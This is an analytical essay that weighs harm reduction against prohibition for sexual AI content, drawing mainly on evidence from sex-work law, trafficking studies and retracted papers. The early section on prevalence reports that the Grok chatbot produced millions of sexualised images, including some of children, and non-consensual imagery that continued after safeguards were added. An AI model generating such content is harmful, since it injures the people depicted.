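# Harm reduction versus prohibition in governing sexual AI content: what the evidence from sex-work law shows

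## Sexual AI content, its harms, and the kinds of law on offer

Sexual AI content is text, imagery, audio or video on a sexual subject made or altered with artificial intelligence. It ranges from erotic stories and companion chatbots (programs that play a friend or lover in conversation) to fake nude photographs of real people. Governments, and the companies that build the software, host it or take payment for it, have to decide how much of this content to allow. Legislators have faced a similar decision about prostitution for more than a century and have passed very different laws, and some people now use the record of those laws to argue about AI. How well such an argument applies depends on the content, since a fake nude of a classmate has little in common with a short story about two invented adults.

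### Four classes of content

Sexual AI content can be classified mainly by identity and consent. Döring and Le (2026), in a guide to research on deepfake pornography, separate wholly synthetic images that resemble nobody from images of a particular person. For images of a particular person, the deciding questions are whether that person is an adult and whether they consented. The four resulting classes are identifiable adults who did not consent, minors, real adults who did consent, and fictional adults.

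Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or with software. Synthetic NCII is made or altered with software, now mostly AI. Much of it comes from nudify tools, which are apps, sites or bots that turn an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual one. The person shown bears the main harm. Döring and Le list damage to privacy, reputation and psychological autonomy, and argue that women suffer more of it because a fabricated sexual image sets off slut-shaming that has no equivalent for men. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, notes that reputations, relationships and mental health can suffer even when viewers know the image is fake. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite as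 background interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation, ruptured social lives and a sense of existential threat.

The harm extends beyond the person shown. Women in politics, journalism and activism may withdraw from public life. Euronews (2026) reports a UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles, 6% of whom had faced deepfakes or manipulated images. Pornography performers are also harmed when someone puts another face on their footage without permission or payment. Döring and Le count performers as a second victim in every case, which seems too strong when software generates the whole body, although its training images may still include performers' work.

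Material depicting minors needs its own class because a child cannot consent, so no licence or check could make it acceptable. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, found more AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512, with girls in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Reports linked to generative AI rose more steeply at the American tip line for child exploitation, from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. However, many of these tips do not establish that AI played any part, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

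Some of the makers are children. Geoffrey Fowler, of the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers in which 44% had seen sexualised AI imagery and nearly one in five had made it or knew someone who had. Nearly two-thirds of that last group said the images involved people they knew. The Jerusalem Post reports a much higher figure from a small online survey, in which 36.3% of teenagers said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent. That figure is hard to reconcile with Fowler's and probably reflects who chose to answer.

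Consenting adults include performers who license their likeness and people who make AI images of themselves. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 makers of sexual AI content. Two were sex workers who used AI to produce more images of themselves, and one also used it to keep up with text messages. Performers can lose money and control because other people steal their content, synthetic performers compete with them, and the profits may go to firms that never consulted them. If a firm uses a licensed face beyond the agreed terms, the performer has not consented to the resulting image, which makes it non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

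Sexual AI content about fictional adults, such as erotic text, invented characters and companion chatbots, depicts no real person, so any harm has to fall on users, on performers who lose work, or on third parties through changed attitudes. Mink and colleagues review the long history of research on pornography and report that it has not established that watching pornography causes sexually violent beliefs or behaviour. They find researchers divided on companion chatbots, with some pointing to reduced loneliness and others to emotional dependence. Their interviewees also valued the material for exploring niche sexual interests, for creative work and for the technical challenge. A ban would take away these benefits, and a fair count of harms has to include that loss.

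The classes overlap. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers depictions of an identifiable individual, but Mink and colleagues point out that no technical specification exists for applying that test to an AI-generated "person", and that human raters disagree considerably about which generated figures are children. Users can also make a supposedly fictional character look like someone real. Three of the 28 interviewees said they had made NCII, although the researchers had recruited mainly in communities whose rules forbid sharing it.

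### How much synthetic NCII there is, and of whom

There is no complete count of sexual AI content or its victims. The available figures cover visits to tools, the output of a single system, victims who know what happened to them, or targets in public view, so they cannot be added into one total.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, counted 181 nudify websites in March 2026. Its report *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their combined audience at just over 40 million unique visitors a month. In 2023 the analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million for 34 providers. These figures measure interest better than abuse, because one person may visit several sites and a visit need not produce an image.

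The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after it gained a one-click image-editing feature, including 23,000 of children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). X limited access to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards five days later. ISD's impression was that Grok had then stopped complying. But Fontana and colleagues looked more closely, at about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok generated an image. They found synthetic NCII in roughly 3% of them, with no sign that it died out over those weeks. Their category is broad, since 42.2% of the requests behind these images involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while others asked for a sexualised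 outfit or a change of pose.

The newest victim survey of AI-generated image-based abuse, from RMIT University in Melbourne, covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced such abuse since turning 18, and almost 87% of those victims reported at least one effect on their lives. An earlier survey across ten countries found 2.2%, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend.

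Sources seem to disagree about whether men or women are targeted more often. In the RMIT survey, men reported the abuse at more than twice the rate of women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women described worse effects, including fear for their safety. In counts of visible material, most targets appear to be women. Fontana and colleagues judged 80.9% of Grok's targets feminine-presenting. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Some of these links were only a nudify tool advertised beside the politician's name. Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, reports that all 29 apps could undress women and only 12 could undress men.

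Both accounts can be accurate. Surveys capture threats, which leave no trace on a website, but miss people who never learned that an image of them exists. That may well include many women whose pictures circulate on forums they do not read. Audits of public sites miss images shared privately between former partners or friends. Hedrih describes a survey of perpetrators in which people more often reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%). This survey and the RMIT study probably draw on the same respondents, since the sample size and the three countries match and Nicola Henry of RMIT worked on both, so the survey is probably not independent support for the RMIT result.

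People no longer need to be famous to be targeted. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets Fontana and colleagues identified. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (June 2026) reports that non-celebrities made up 55.78% of targets on 4chan, an anonymous image board where users trade requests. According to the paper, earlier work missed this shift partly because images of ordinary people are scattered and attract little press.

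### Why people make it

In the perpetrator survey Hedrih describes, 3.2% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Makers mostly said they were trying out the technology or showing off, and sharers mostly said it was for fun. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers did it for money. The most common targets were current and former sexual partners.

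ISD analysed about 110,000 online posts and found darker motives. Sexual gratification was present throughout, but mixed with a wish to degrade and control. One user asked for pictures of a teacher in order to endanger her job. Others deliberately posted the result where the target would see it. On 4chan, people who fulfil requests earn admiration. ISD concluded that power and control are more fundamental motives than sex.

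Each account has an obvious bias, since respondents have reason to tell a pollster they were joking and a forum devoted to abuse attracts the most hostile abusers. The mix of motives still matters for policy, because someone who wants sexual images in general might settle for fictional ones if these were legal and easy to get, while someone who wants to humiliate a particular woman would have no use for them. Sellers, by contrast, respond to costs and revenue. ISD found images on sale for as little as a dollar and one site claiming to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million in commissions.

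### Prohibition and harm reduction

Prohibition means banning an activity, with penalties, to end it. Harm reduction means judging a policy by how much harm remains, and reducing that harm even where the activity continues.

Harm reduction developed among people who inject drugs. In 1984 a drug users' union in Amsterdam began handing out clean syringes to slow the spread of hepatitis B. HIV soon made shared needles far more dangerous, and Liverpool and other cities opened their own exchanges. In 1988 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs endorsed the approach, concluding that HIV threatened individual and public health more than drug misuse did. The council still hoped people would stop using drugs, but it ranked safer injecting as more urgent. Public health researchers then applied this thinking to sex work. *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health* (Platt,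 Grenfell and colleagues, 2018), a review of 134 studies, describes how the "risk environment", a concept devised to explain drug-related harm, was extended to HIV and violence among sex workers.

Prohibition is a kind of law, and harm reduction is a way of judging laws, so a ban can be the best choice on harm-reduction grounds if it leaves less harm than the alternatives. Harm reduction conflicts with the view that a ban should stay even if another law would leave less harm. Some hold that all sex work is itself violence against women and that the state should repress it for that reason; their opponents reply that adults can and do consent to sex for money. The word "prohibitionist" can also confuse readers, since McKenna and Boyd's *Examining Alternatives to Criminalizing Sex Work in the United States*, written for a think tank that favours such alternatives, applies it even to places that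 criminalise only part of the trade.

### Five legal models for sex work

Platt and colleagues sort the world's sex-work laws into five models. The table lists these alongside three regimes that can also describe rules for AI content: permissive (allowed under general law), restricted (allowed only under conditions, such as age or consent checks) and prohibited (banned). The country examples follow Platt and colleagues' 2018 classification.

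| Model | What the law does | Example | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full criminalisation | Makes selling, buying and organising sex work crimes | United States, apart from Nevada's legal brothels | Prohibited |
| Partial criminalisation | Penalises some activities, such as soliciting or running a brothel | India | Between restricted and prohibited |
| Client criminalisation (the Nordic or Equality Model) | Makes buying sex a crime and selling it not | Sweden, since 1999 | Prohibited for the buyer only |
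| Regulatory model | Allows sex work only in licensed places or for registered people | Germany | Restricted |
| Decriminalisation | Removes criminal penalties for adult sex work and applies ordinary labour and criminal law | New Zealand, since 2003 | Permissive |

Laws don't always fit these labels neatly. Countries that criminalise clients usually keep offences against brothel-keeping, which can apply to sex workers who share premises. New Zealand, the permissive case, bars migrants without permanent residency from sex work. For AI content, a restricted regime might require an age check before an erotic chat, or proof of a person's consent before software accepts an image of their face. The European Union has prohibited nudify tools since 2 December 2026.

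All five models criminalise coerced sex work and the involvement of minors, and they differ only over consenting adults. Synthetic NCII and material depicting minors therefore resemble what is already illegal under every model. The comparison between Sweden's law and New Zealand's bears more directly on consenting performers, and more loosely on fiction, where nobody sells sex. Sex-work law may still offer lessons about bans in general, such as whether they reduce an activity or make it harder to see, and how they harm the people they are meant to protect. Each class of content should be assessed separately for which regime leaves the least harm.

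## Do sex-work laws make sex workers safer?

*Systematic review of sexual violence against sex workers* (Püffel, Orbay and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys from around the world and estimated that 26% of sex workers had ever experienced sexual violence. Individual surveys varied widely, so the true figure for any one country could be well above or below that. Few people on any side dispute that violence against sex workers is a large problem, but they disagree about whether the law makes it better or worse. Public health researchers have mostly compared sex workers who have had trouble with the police with those who have not. Economists have looked at what happened to crime figures when a country or state changed its law, and some of their most quoted results have turned out to be wrong.

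### Policing and violence

The 2018 review by Platt and colleagues remains the main source on policing. It covers 40 quantitative and 94 qualitative studies, and the reviewers pooled 20 of the quantitative ones. They defined repressive policing to include arrest, prison, workplace raids, confiscation of condoms, extortion, and violence by officers. Sex workers who had experienced any of these had 2.99 times the odds of physical or sexual violence from clients or other people, compared with those who had not.

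The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who don't. If 20 of every 100 sex workers with no police trouble suffer violence, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 2.99, those who have had police trouble would have odds of about 0.75, or 43 in every 100, so their risk is roughly double although their odds are triple. The 95% confidence interval, a range that expresses statistical uncertainty, runs from 1.96 to 4.57, or 33 to 53 in every 100 in this example. Platt and colleagues also found higher odds of HIV or another sexually transmitted infection (odds ratio 1.87) and of sex without a condom (odds ratio 1.42, with an interval that only just excludes no difference).

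The qualitative studies help explain why. Street workers who expect a police patrol move to quieter places, away from colleagues who might notice trouble. They have less time to judge a client and agree terms before going off with him. Some stop carrying condoms. A woman who has paid bribes to an officer, or been assaulted by one, has little reason to report a violent client to the police. Platt and colleagues found that arrests of clients could also push sex workers into isolated places. Some of that evidence comes from Vancouver, where police guidelines from 2013 put sex workers' safety ahead of enforcement but officers kept arresting buyers. Some comes from interviews with 26 sex workers in Sweden, in a study co-written by the founder of a sex workers' rights organisation.

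These accounts are plausible and come from many countries, but the numbers can't establish cause because every study in the review was observational. A woman who works on the street at night is more likely than an escort to be arrested, and she is also more likely to be attacked, whatever the police do. The pooled estimates adjust for such differences only as far as each study measured them. Few studies recorded whether an arrest was related to sex work or to something else, such as drugs.

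The review's pooled figures are good evidence that police harassment of sex workers is associated with more violence against them, but much weaker evidence about which law to pass. The odds ratio of 2.99 compares people with and without bad experiences of the police, often in the same city and under the same law. Police may harass sex workers or ignore them whether the law is liberal or harsh. Platt and colleagues found no quantitative study of decriminalisation, and none that isolated the effect of criminalising clients.

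### How few studies compare the laws themselves

Two later reviews sorted their studies by legal model and found the same gap. *Sex Worker Health Outcomes in High-Income Countries of Varied Regulatory Environments* (McCann, Crawford and Hallett, 2021) covered 95 quantitative studies published between 1978 and 2019. Püffel and colleagues covered 207 studies published since 2013, with almost 158,000 participants.

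| Legal model | Studies in Püffel and colleagues | Studies in McCann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full criminalisation | 98 | 10 |
| Partial criminalisation | 65 | 56 |
| Client criminalisation | 15 | 1 |
| Regulatory model | 6 | 18 |
| Decriminalisation | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed or not specified | 22 | 5 |

Püffel and colleagues planned to test whether the legal model changed the link between sexual violence and ill health, but they had too little data. The only study they included from a decriminalised setting was qualitative, so it provided no figure for the comparison. They also classified countries by the law as written, regardless of how police enforce it, which would make any real difference harder to detect even with more studies.

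McCann and colleagues concluded that sex workers had better health outcomes where their work was legal or decriminalised. They drew this from separate studies with different participants and methods. Only one of those studies came from a country that bans buying sex, so the comparison can't support a conclusion about the Swedish approach. Püffel and colleagues write in their introduction that decriminalisation is associated with less violence, citing Platt and colleagues among others, but the evidence behind that statement is mostly qualitative.

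### New Zealand

New Zealand is the natural place to look for better evidence because it fully decriminalised sex work in 2003. Its Prostitution Reform Act gives sex workers an explicit right to refuse a client at any point, even after taking a booking. The Act also set up a Prostitution Law Review Committee to check the results. The committee's 2008 report relied heavily on a survey of 772 sex workers by researchers at the Christchurch School of Medicine.

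The clearest result in the law's favour is that more than 60% of those surveyed felt better able to refuse a client than before the law changed. But about a third said that in the past year they had felt they had to accept a client they did not want. The committee was more guarded about violence. Most sex workers thought the Act could do little about it, and few who had been attacked had gone to the police. Most people in a position to comment thought that sex workers had become more willing to report violence, though less often willing to see a case through to court.

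This evidence is self-reported, relies on people's memories of a change, and has no comparison group. Many respondents started sex work after 2003, so they could not compare conditions before and after the reform. The New Zealand Prostitutes' Collective, which had campaigned for the reform, helped the researchers reach participants. This probably improved access but may also have affected who took part. Still, the findings fit the pathways that Platt and colleagues describe, in which workers who do not fear arrest can take their time and turn clients away. Platt and colleagues also write that New Zealand workers reported better safety at work and better emotional health. The law did not remove stigma. McCann and colleagues cite research by Gillian Abel, a New Zealand public health researcher, in which sex workers often hid their job from doctors because they feared how they would be treated.

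Evidence from New Zealand suggests that decriminalisation gave many sex workers more control over which clients they saw. It is much less clear whether decriminalisation reduced violence.

### Rhode Island's accidental experiment

The case of Rhode Island, in the United States, is closer to an experiment. In 1980 the state's legislature rewrote its prostitution law, mainly to deal with street soliciting, and left no offence that covered paid sex indoors. UCLA Luskin's *Decriminalized Prostitution in Rhode Island Led to Fewer Rape, Gonorrhea Cases* reports that Manisha Shah and her co-author, the two economists who later studied the case, found it strange that a state could legalise indoor prostitution by accident and that practically nobody would know for 23 years. In 2003 a judge confirmed the gap, and indoor sex work became openly legal. The state closed the gap in 2009.

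*Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* (Cunningham and Shah, 2014) used those six years to estimate the effect on the whole population. Because nobody can observe what Rhode Island would have looked like without the court ruling, the study used synthetic control, a method that builds a substitute from other places. It weights states that did not change their law so that, combined, they match Rhode Island's rape figures as closely as possible in the years before 2003. Any gap between Rhode Island and its substitute after 2003 is the estimated effect of the change.

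In a 2018 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Cunningham and Shah estimated 824 fewer reported rapes between 2004 and 2009, a fall of 31%, and 1,035 fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women, a fall of 39%.

The result has attracted plenty of opposition, some of it little more than disbelief. The Independent's opinion piece *No, decriminalising prostitution won't reduce sexual violence* rejects the conclusion outright. A more substantial objection is that the study relies on one small state changing its law once, so anything else that happened in Rhode Island around 2003, such as a new way of recording sexual offences, could have produced the same gap. Synthetic control helps account for trends that Rhode Island shared with other states, but not for other local changes that happened at the same time. The study also measures only rapes reported to the police, which are only some of all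 rapes. Its data cover victims across the whole state, so it does not show directly that sex workers became safer.

It is also unclear why rape would have fallen. Some men who would otherwise have committed rape might have bought sex instead, which would be a substitution effect. Sex workers might have moved indoors, where violence is less common. Police might have spent less time on prostitution and more on other crimes. These explanations have different implications for other laws, and a fall in the state's total can't distinguish between them. The estimate passed peer review but does not appear to have had the hostile re-analysis that the Swedish findings received. It deserves to be taken seriously, though it comes from one state and nobody has reproduced it elsewhere.

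### The Swedish paper and its retraction

In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published *Banning the purchase of sex increases cases of rape* in the *Journal of Population Economics*. He concluded that Sweden's 1999 ban on buying sex had raised the number of rapes by 44% to 62%. He theorized that fines made prostitution more expensive and some men turned to rape instead. The finding spread quickly on social media because it seemed to show that the best-known law against buying sex had backfired badly.

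In their slides for *Does banning the purchase of sex increase cases of rape*, the economists Joop Adema, Olle Folke and Johanna Rickne doubt the size of the effect. They note that reported rapes in Sweden were flat around 1999 and that police issued only 10 fines for buying sex that year, with nearly all such fines in the three largest cities. They put the expected cost to a buyer at about a tenth of an American cent. It is difficult to see how so small a risk could have changed men's behaviour across the country.

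The main error was statistical. Ciacci had monthly data for Swedish regions from 1997 to 2014 and looked for a sudden jump when the ban began, a method called regression discontinuity in time. His model included a variable for the ban, which switched on in January 1999 and stayed on, and separate variables for each calendar year and each month of the year. The year variables from 1999 onwards add up to exactly the ban variable, so no calculation can separate their effects, a problem economists call perfect collinearity.

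Statistical software deals with the problem by dropping variables until it can produce an estimate. Here it kept the variable for the ban and dropped others, including the one for December. According to Adema and colleagues, the estimate for the full period reflected the ordinary difference between December and January and had nothing to do with the law.

Folke asked for the data on 19 March 2024 and posted his criticism on X the next day, before Ciacci had replied. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026) reports that Ciacci then offered to write a joint paper and later sent his code but not his data. He regards the posts about him as harassment, which Folke and Rickne deny.

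The journal set up a committee of one of its editors and two outside experts, including Scott Cunningham of the Rhode Island study, whose own results pointed in the same direction as Ciacci's. The chair's June 2024 report, *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci* (Flores-Lagunes, 2024), found no misconduct but called the problem a "fundamental error" that neither Ciacci nor the peer reviewers had noticed. The committee thought the true estimate was probably smaller and less precise than the published one. It was less convinced than the critics that seasonal patterns explained the result, since it saw little difference between neighbouring months. Its main objection was that the result depended on which variables the software discarded. It also regretted how the critics had treated Ciacci.

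Ciacci then reworked his analysis under the journal's instructions. In October, Flores-Lagunes told him that the draft was "far away from something we can publish". In March 2025 the journal published a later version as a separate article, which concluded that the original results were not robust. Adema and colleagues point out that the large effects in that article disappeared when the analysis weighted regions by population, or used the number of rapes instead of its logarithm.

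*Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* (Adema, Folke and Rickne, 2025) showed that the four other methods in the original paper had similar faults. Several relied on the timing of fines, but Ciacci had used police reports of sex purchases instead. In 1999 there were 94 such reports and 10 fines. Another method used distance to airports but left out five of Sweden's six largest. The journal refused to publish the re-analysis, and Adema, Folke and Rickne complained to its publisher, Springer Nature, and to the Committee on Publication Ethics. In June 2025 the journal retracted the original paper. The retraction notice, which Ciacci (2025) later released with his letters to the publisher, describes the results as incorrect and unsupported by the data.

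Ciacci still rejects the decision. He argues that a result isn't false just because it changes with the method, and that the journal had already considered retraction and chosen to publish a second article instead. In his reply, *Re-analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)*, he maintains that the large estimate did not come from a coding mistake. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025) answered in *Still no reform effect, just overfitted control functions and inflated precision* that his new estimates came from curves flexible enough to fit random movements in the data. Their slides show that his preferred model also produced large "effects" at many dates when no law had changed, so its estimate for the January 1999 ban can't be trusted.

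The Committee on Publication Ethics decided that the journal had followed due process. It also accepted Ciacci's logical point that a statistically insignificant result does not prove the effect is zero. His university cleared him of misconduct but found that his work lacked rigour. In the most recent assessment, the peer-reviewed article *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026) re-examine both of Ciacci's papers and find no increase in rape once the analysis matches the methods he described.

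So the claim that Sweden's ban raised rape by half has no support left, though the ban may still have had some effect on sexual violence. The law started everywhere on the same day, which leaves no unaffected region to compare with. Adema also gives this as a reason such reforms are hard to study. The flat trend makes a jump of 44% very hard to believe, but a small rise or fall could easily have gone unnoticed. Another Swedish paper on this subject failed as well. In June 2023 SITE, an economics institute in Stockholm, withdrew the 2019 working paper *Prostitution and Violence* after finding a coding error that meant nobody could replicate the results.

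### The European study that still stands

A third claim of this kind comes from *Do Prostitution Laws Affect Rape Rates* (Gao and Petrova, 2022), which covers much of Europe. Gao and Petrova compared countries that changed their prostitution laws between 1990 and 2017 with countries that had not yet done so or never did. They concluded that liberalising prostitution lowered rape rates, that prohibiting it raised them by much more, and that bans on buying sex had the strongest effect. This design is better than Ciacci's in principle, because countries changed their laws at different times and can serve as comparisons for one another.

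The paper's data conflict with official statistics. An anonymous data scientist wrote to the *Journal of Law and Economics*, which had published the paper, and Retraction Watch (2023) posted the emails. For Sweden in 1998, 1999 and 2000, the paper's file had rape rates of 14, 14 and 25 per 100,000 people, while the official rates were 22, 24 and 23. The file thus contained a 79% jump just after the ban that does not appear in the official figures. For Spain, which liberalised in 1995, the file had about 4 per 100,000, while the United Nations had about 14. Both discrepancies favour the paper's conclusion.

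Another of the data scientist's objections is weaker. The original analysis used one variable for "two or more years after the law changed", and the effect disappeared when the data scientist replaced it with a variable for the second year alone. But grouping later years is common practice, and the replacement treats the years after the second as comparison years, which would tend to hide a lasting effect.

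Gao and Petrova (2023), in *Reply to the anonymous reader's comments*, said they had filled gaps in the European Union's statistics from United Nations and national sources, and that official figures are often revised. They also repeated the analysis without Sweden, Spain, Britain and Germany, and prohibition still appeared to add 8.5 rapes per 100,000 people. The average rate in that sample was 8.6, so the estimate implies that a ban roughly doubles recorded rape, a larger effect than Ciacci reported. The estimate is also based on very few countries. The remaining countries with purchase bans include France and Ireland, and the data end within about a year of their laws taking effect.

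Changes in the legal definition of rape are another problem. Sweden widened its definition in 2005, for instance, and recorded offences rose. Gao and Petrova replied that their model accounts for fixed differences between countries and for trends common to all of them, but a change in one country's definition is neither. They checked that other crimes did not change after prostitution reforms, but that check can't detect the effect of a wider definition of rape, which changes only the rape figures. Women may also be readier to report an assault in countries that ban buying sex. The data scientist noted that a European survey found similar rates of self-reported rape in Sweden, Hungary and Bulgaria, although police record far more in Sweden. Luba Fein, a feminist writer, similarly argues in *A new study suggests that the sex industry saves women from rape* (2023) that reported rape is a poor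 measure of rape.

The journal's editor declined to investigate, according to Retraction Watch's *Editor won't investigate data concerns about paper linking anti-prostitution laws*. The paper appears not to have been retracted or corrected, but that reflects the editor's decision and doesn't mean anyone has resolved the discrepancies. Gao and Petrova also pointed to similar findings elsewhere, including in Sweden, but two Swedish papers in this literature have since been retracted. They noted that they had studied one effect of the Nordic model and were not judging it as a whole. Until someone rebuilds the dataset from official sources, the study's findings are too uncertain to carry much weight in a decision about any law.

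### The case for banning the purchase of sex

Supporters of client criminalisation can fairly say that the most dramatic evidence against it has not held up. But their case never depended on rape statistics, since many of them hold that prostitution is itself violence against women. On this view, a person who needs the money has not freely consented to sex, and the buyer uses the payment to overcome her unwillingness. Sweden's government introduced its ban on buying sex in 1998 as part of a package of laws on violence against women, alongside measures against domestic abuse and rape.

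The unequal treatment of buyers and sellers follows from this. If prostitution is something men do to women, punishing the women makes no more sense than punishing the victim of an assault, and the law should punish the man who pays. Supporters also expect this approach to make women safer, because a woman who can legally sell sex can report a violent client without risking arrest, and the client, who is already breaking the law, has more to lose. Above all, they want fewer people in prostitution and help for those who want to leave. *Myth prostitution stops men raping women*, by the British campaign group Nordic Model Now, goes further and argues that prostitution makes rape more likely because a market in women's bodies teaches men to feel entitled to them.

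Opponents, who think adults can consent to paid sex, reply that treating every sale as an assault makes it harder to notice the sales that really are assaults. Püffel and colleagues call the belief that violence is intrinsic to sex work a misconception that distorts the debate, and attribute the violence to stigma and the conditions the law creates. Their review had too little data to test that explanation, and evidence about rates of assault cannot settle the question for someone who regards paid sex itself as assault. People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the law if some want to make sex work safer and others want to end it.

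The practical claims are easier to test, at least in principle. According to Adema and colleagues, Sweden's official inquiry of 2010 found that women in prostitution were no less safe as a result of the trade going underground. But interviews in Sweden reviewed by Platt and colleagues pointed to displacement and greater danger in some kinds of sex work. People responsible for each source had a stake in the answer. The government had instructed the inquiry to assume that buying sex would remain a crime, and a campaigner for sex workers' rights co-wrote the interview study.

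The law's design also keeps it from working as promised. A seller who relies on her clients for income has a reason to help them avoid the police, by meeting somewhere quiet or by skipping questions that would make them nervous. Brothel-keeping laws can still be used against two women who share a flat for safety. A government that accepted the whole abolitionist argument could fix the brothel-keeping problem without legalising the purchase of sex.

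## Do sex-work laws shrink the trade or the exploitation in it?

Supporters of client criminalisation expect a smaller trade to contain less exploitation. Supporters of legal sex work expect exploitation to fall because brothel owners and clients who can deal openly with willing workers have less use for coerced ones. The size of the trade and the amount of exploitation in it could therefore move in opposite directions, and both are hard to measure. Many sex workers avoid official counts. Traffickers, who recruit, move or hold people by force, deception or abuse of their vulnerability to exploit them, have reason to hide their victims.

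### Scale and substitution

The economists Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2013), in *Does legalized prostitution increase human trafficking?*, start from a country where prostitution is illegal. The threat of prosecution deters some clients and some people who would otherwise sell sex, and those who do sell it charge more to make up for the risk. If the country legalises prostitution, clients and sellers who feared prosecution enter the market and the trade grows. Through this scale effect, the number of trafficked people rises as long as their share of the trade stays the same.

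But the proportion of sex workers who are trafficked may fall. A legal brothel owner has good reason to hire citizens and migrants with work permits, since he could lose his business for employing a trafficked woman. This replacement of trafficked workers with legal ones is the substitution effect. Cho and colleagues doubt that it would ever end trafficking completely, because too few legal residents may want the work, some clients look for women from distant countries, and a pimp can keep more of the earnings of someone who has nowhere to complain. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

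Estimates that Cho and colleagues cite put the number of sex workers in Sweden at 2,500 in 1999, when the ban on buying sex began, and 1,500 in 2002. Other estimates put trafficking victims in the early 2000s at between 200 and 600 a year, or 13% to 40% of the smaller trade. For the substitution effect to have increased the number of victims, trafficked people would have had to make up less than 8% of the trade before 1999 on the low estimate, or less than 24% on the high one. Cho and colleagues think such a large shift unlikely, but there were no national figures for victims before the ban, so nobody can check.

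### Legal prostitution and reported trafficking

To test which effect is larger in practice, Cho and colleagues used a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime index that scores countries from 0 (no reported inflow of trafficked people) to 5 (very high reported inflows), based on publications by 113 institutions between 1996 and 2003. They compared countries where prostitution was legal with countries where it was not, adjusting for income, population, rule of law, democracy, religion, existing migrants and world region.

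Countries with legal prostitution had larger reported inflows of human trafficking. The baseline chance of a country falling in the second-highest inflow category was 12.1%, and it was 12.8 percentage points higher where prostitution was legal. The result held when Cho and colleagues dropped each region in turn, and in almost all of 3,303 versions of the analysis with different control variables.

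The association depends more on the sample than on the choice of controls. The article describes a cross-section of up to 150 countries, but the association is no longer statistically significant once low-income countries are included. Cho and colleagues argue that poor countries are rarely destinations for traffickers because clients there have little money and many local people can be exploited. That is reasonable, but the finding therefore comes from a smaller group of richer countries, 116 of them in the robustness tests.

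A more serious problem is that the index measures reports of trafficking. Nearly half of the 113 institutions were in Western Europe or North America. A country with active police, charities and journalists will score higher than one without them, even if both have the same number of victims. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this, and some versions of their analysis adjust for press freedom. But democracies were 13.4 percentage points more likely to fall in the second-highest category, almost the same as the difference for legal prostitution. Cho and colleagues expected democracies to receive more trafficked people because their borders are more open. Democracies are probably also better at noticing and publicising trafficking, and countries with liberal prostitution laws may be too.

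Even with perfect counts, a cross-section compares different countries over the same period, so it can't show what happens when one country changes its law. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and add case studies. In Germany, which legalised brothel-keeping and other third-party involvement in 2002, estimates of trafficking victims rose from 9,870–19,740 in 2001 to 12,350–24,700 in 2003. The upper figure is exactly double the lower one in each year, which suggests that someone multiplied a count of known victims by fixed factors. If so, better detection alone could have produced the rise. Cho and colleagues also compare Sweden with its more liberal neighbours, but Sweden's trade was already small in 1999, when it had 2,500 sex workers, or about 28 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with roughly 180 per 100,000 in Germany a few years later.

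Before Cho and colleagues, only two quantitative studies had examined whether legal prostitution affects trafficking. One, of country pairs worldwide, found no effect in its main analysis, while the other found more trafficking in European countries with legal prostitution. Cho and colleagues give some reason to doubt that legalisation reliably reduces trafficking, but only weak evidence that it causes more. They do not recommend a ban, since legal status might greatly improve working conditions.

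### Northern Ireland's ban on buying sex

Northern Ireland offers rarer evidence because its government studied the trade before and after changing the law. The *Human Trafficking and Exploitation (Criminal Justice and Support for Victims) Act* (2015) made paying for sex an offence from June 2015 and required the Department of Justice to publicise the change in advance and review it after three years. The Department had published a baseline study in October 2014. According to National Ugly Mugs' *'Swedish Model' promotes harassment* (2019), Caoimhe Ní Dhónaill, who co-wrote the later review, described it as the first in any country with data from before and after such a law.

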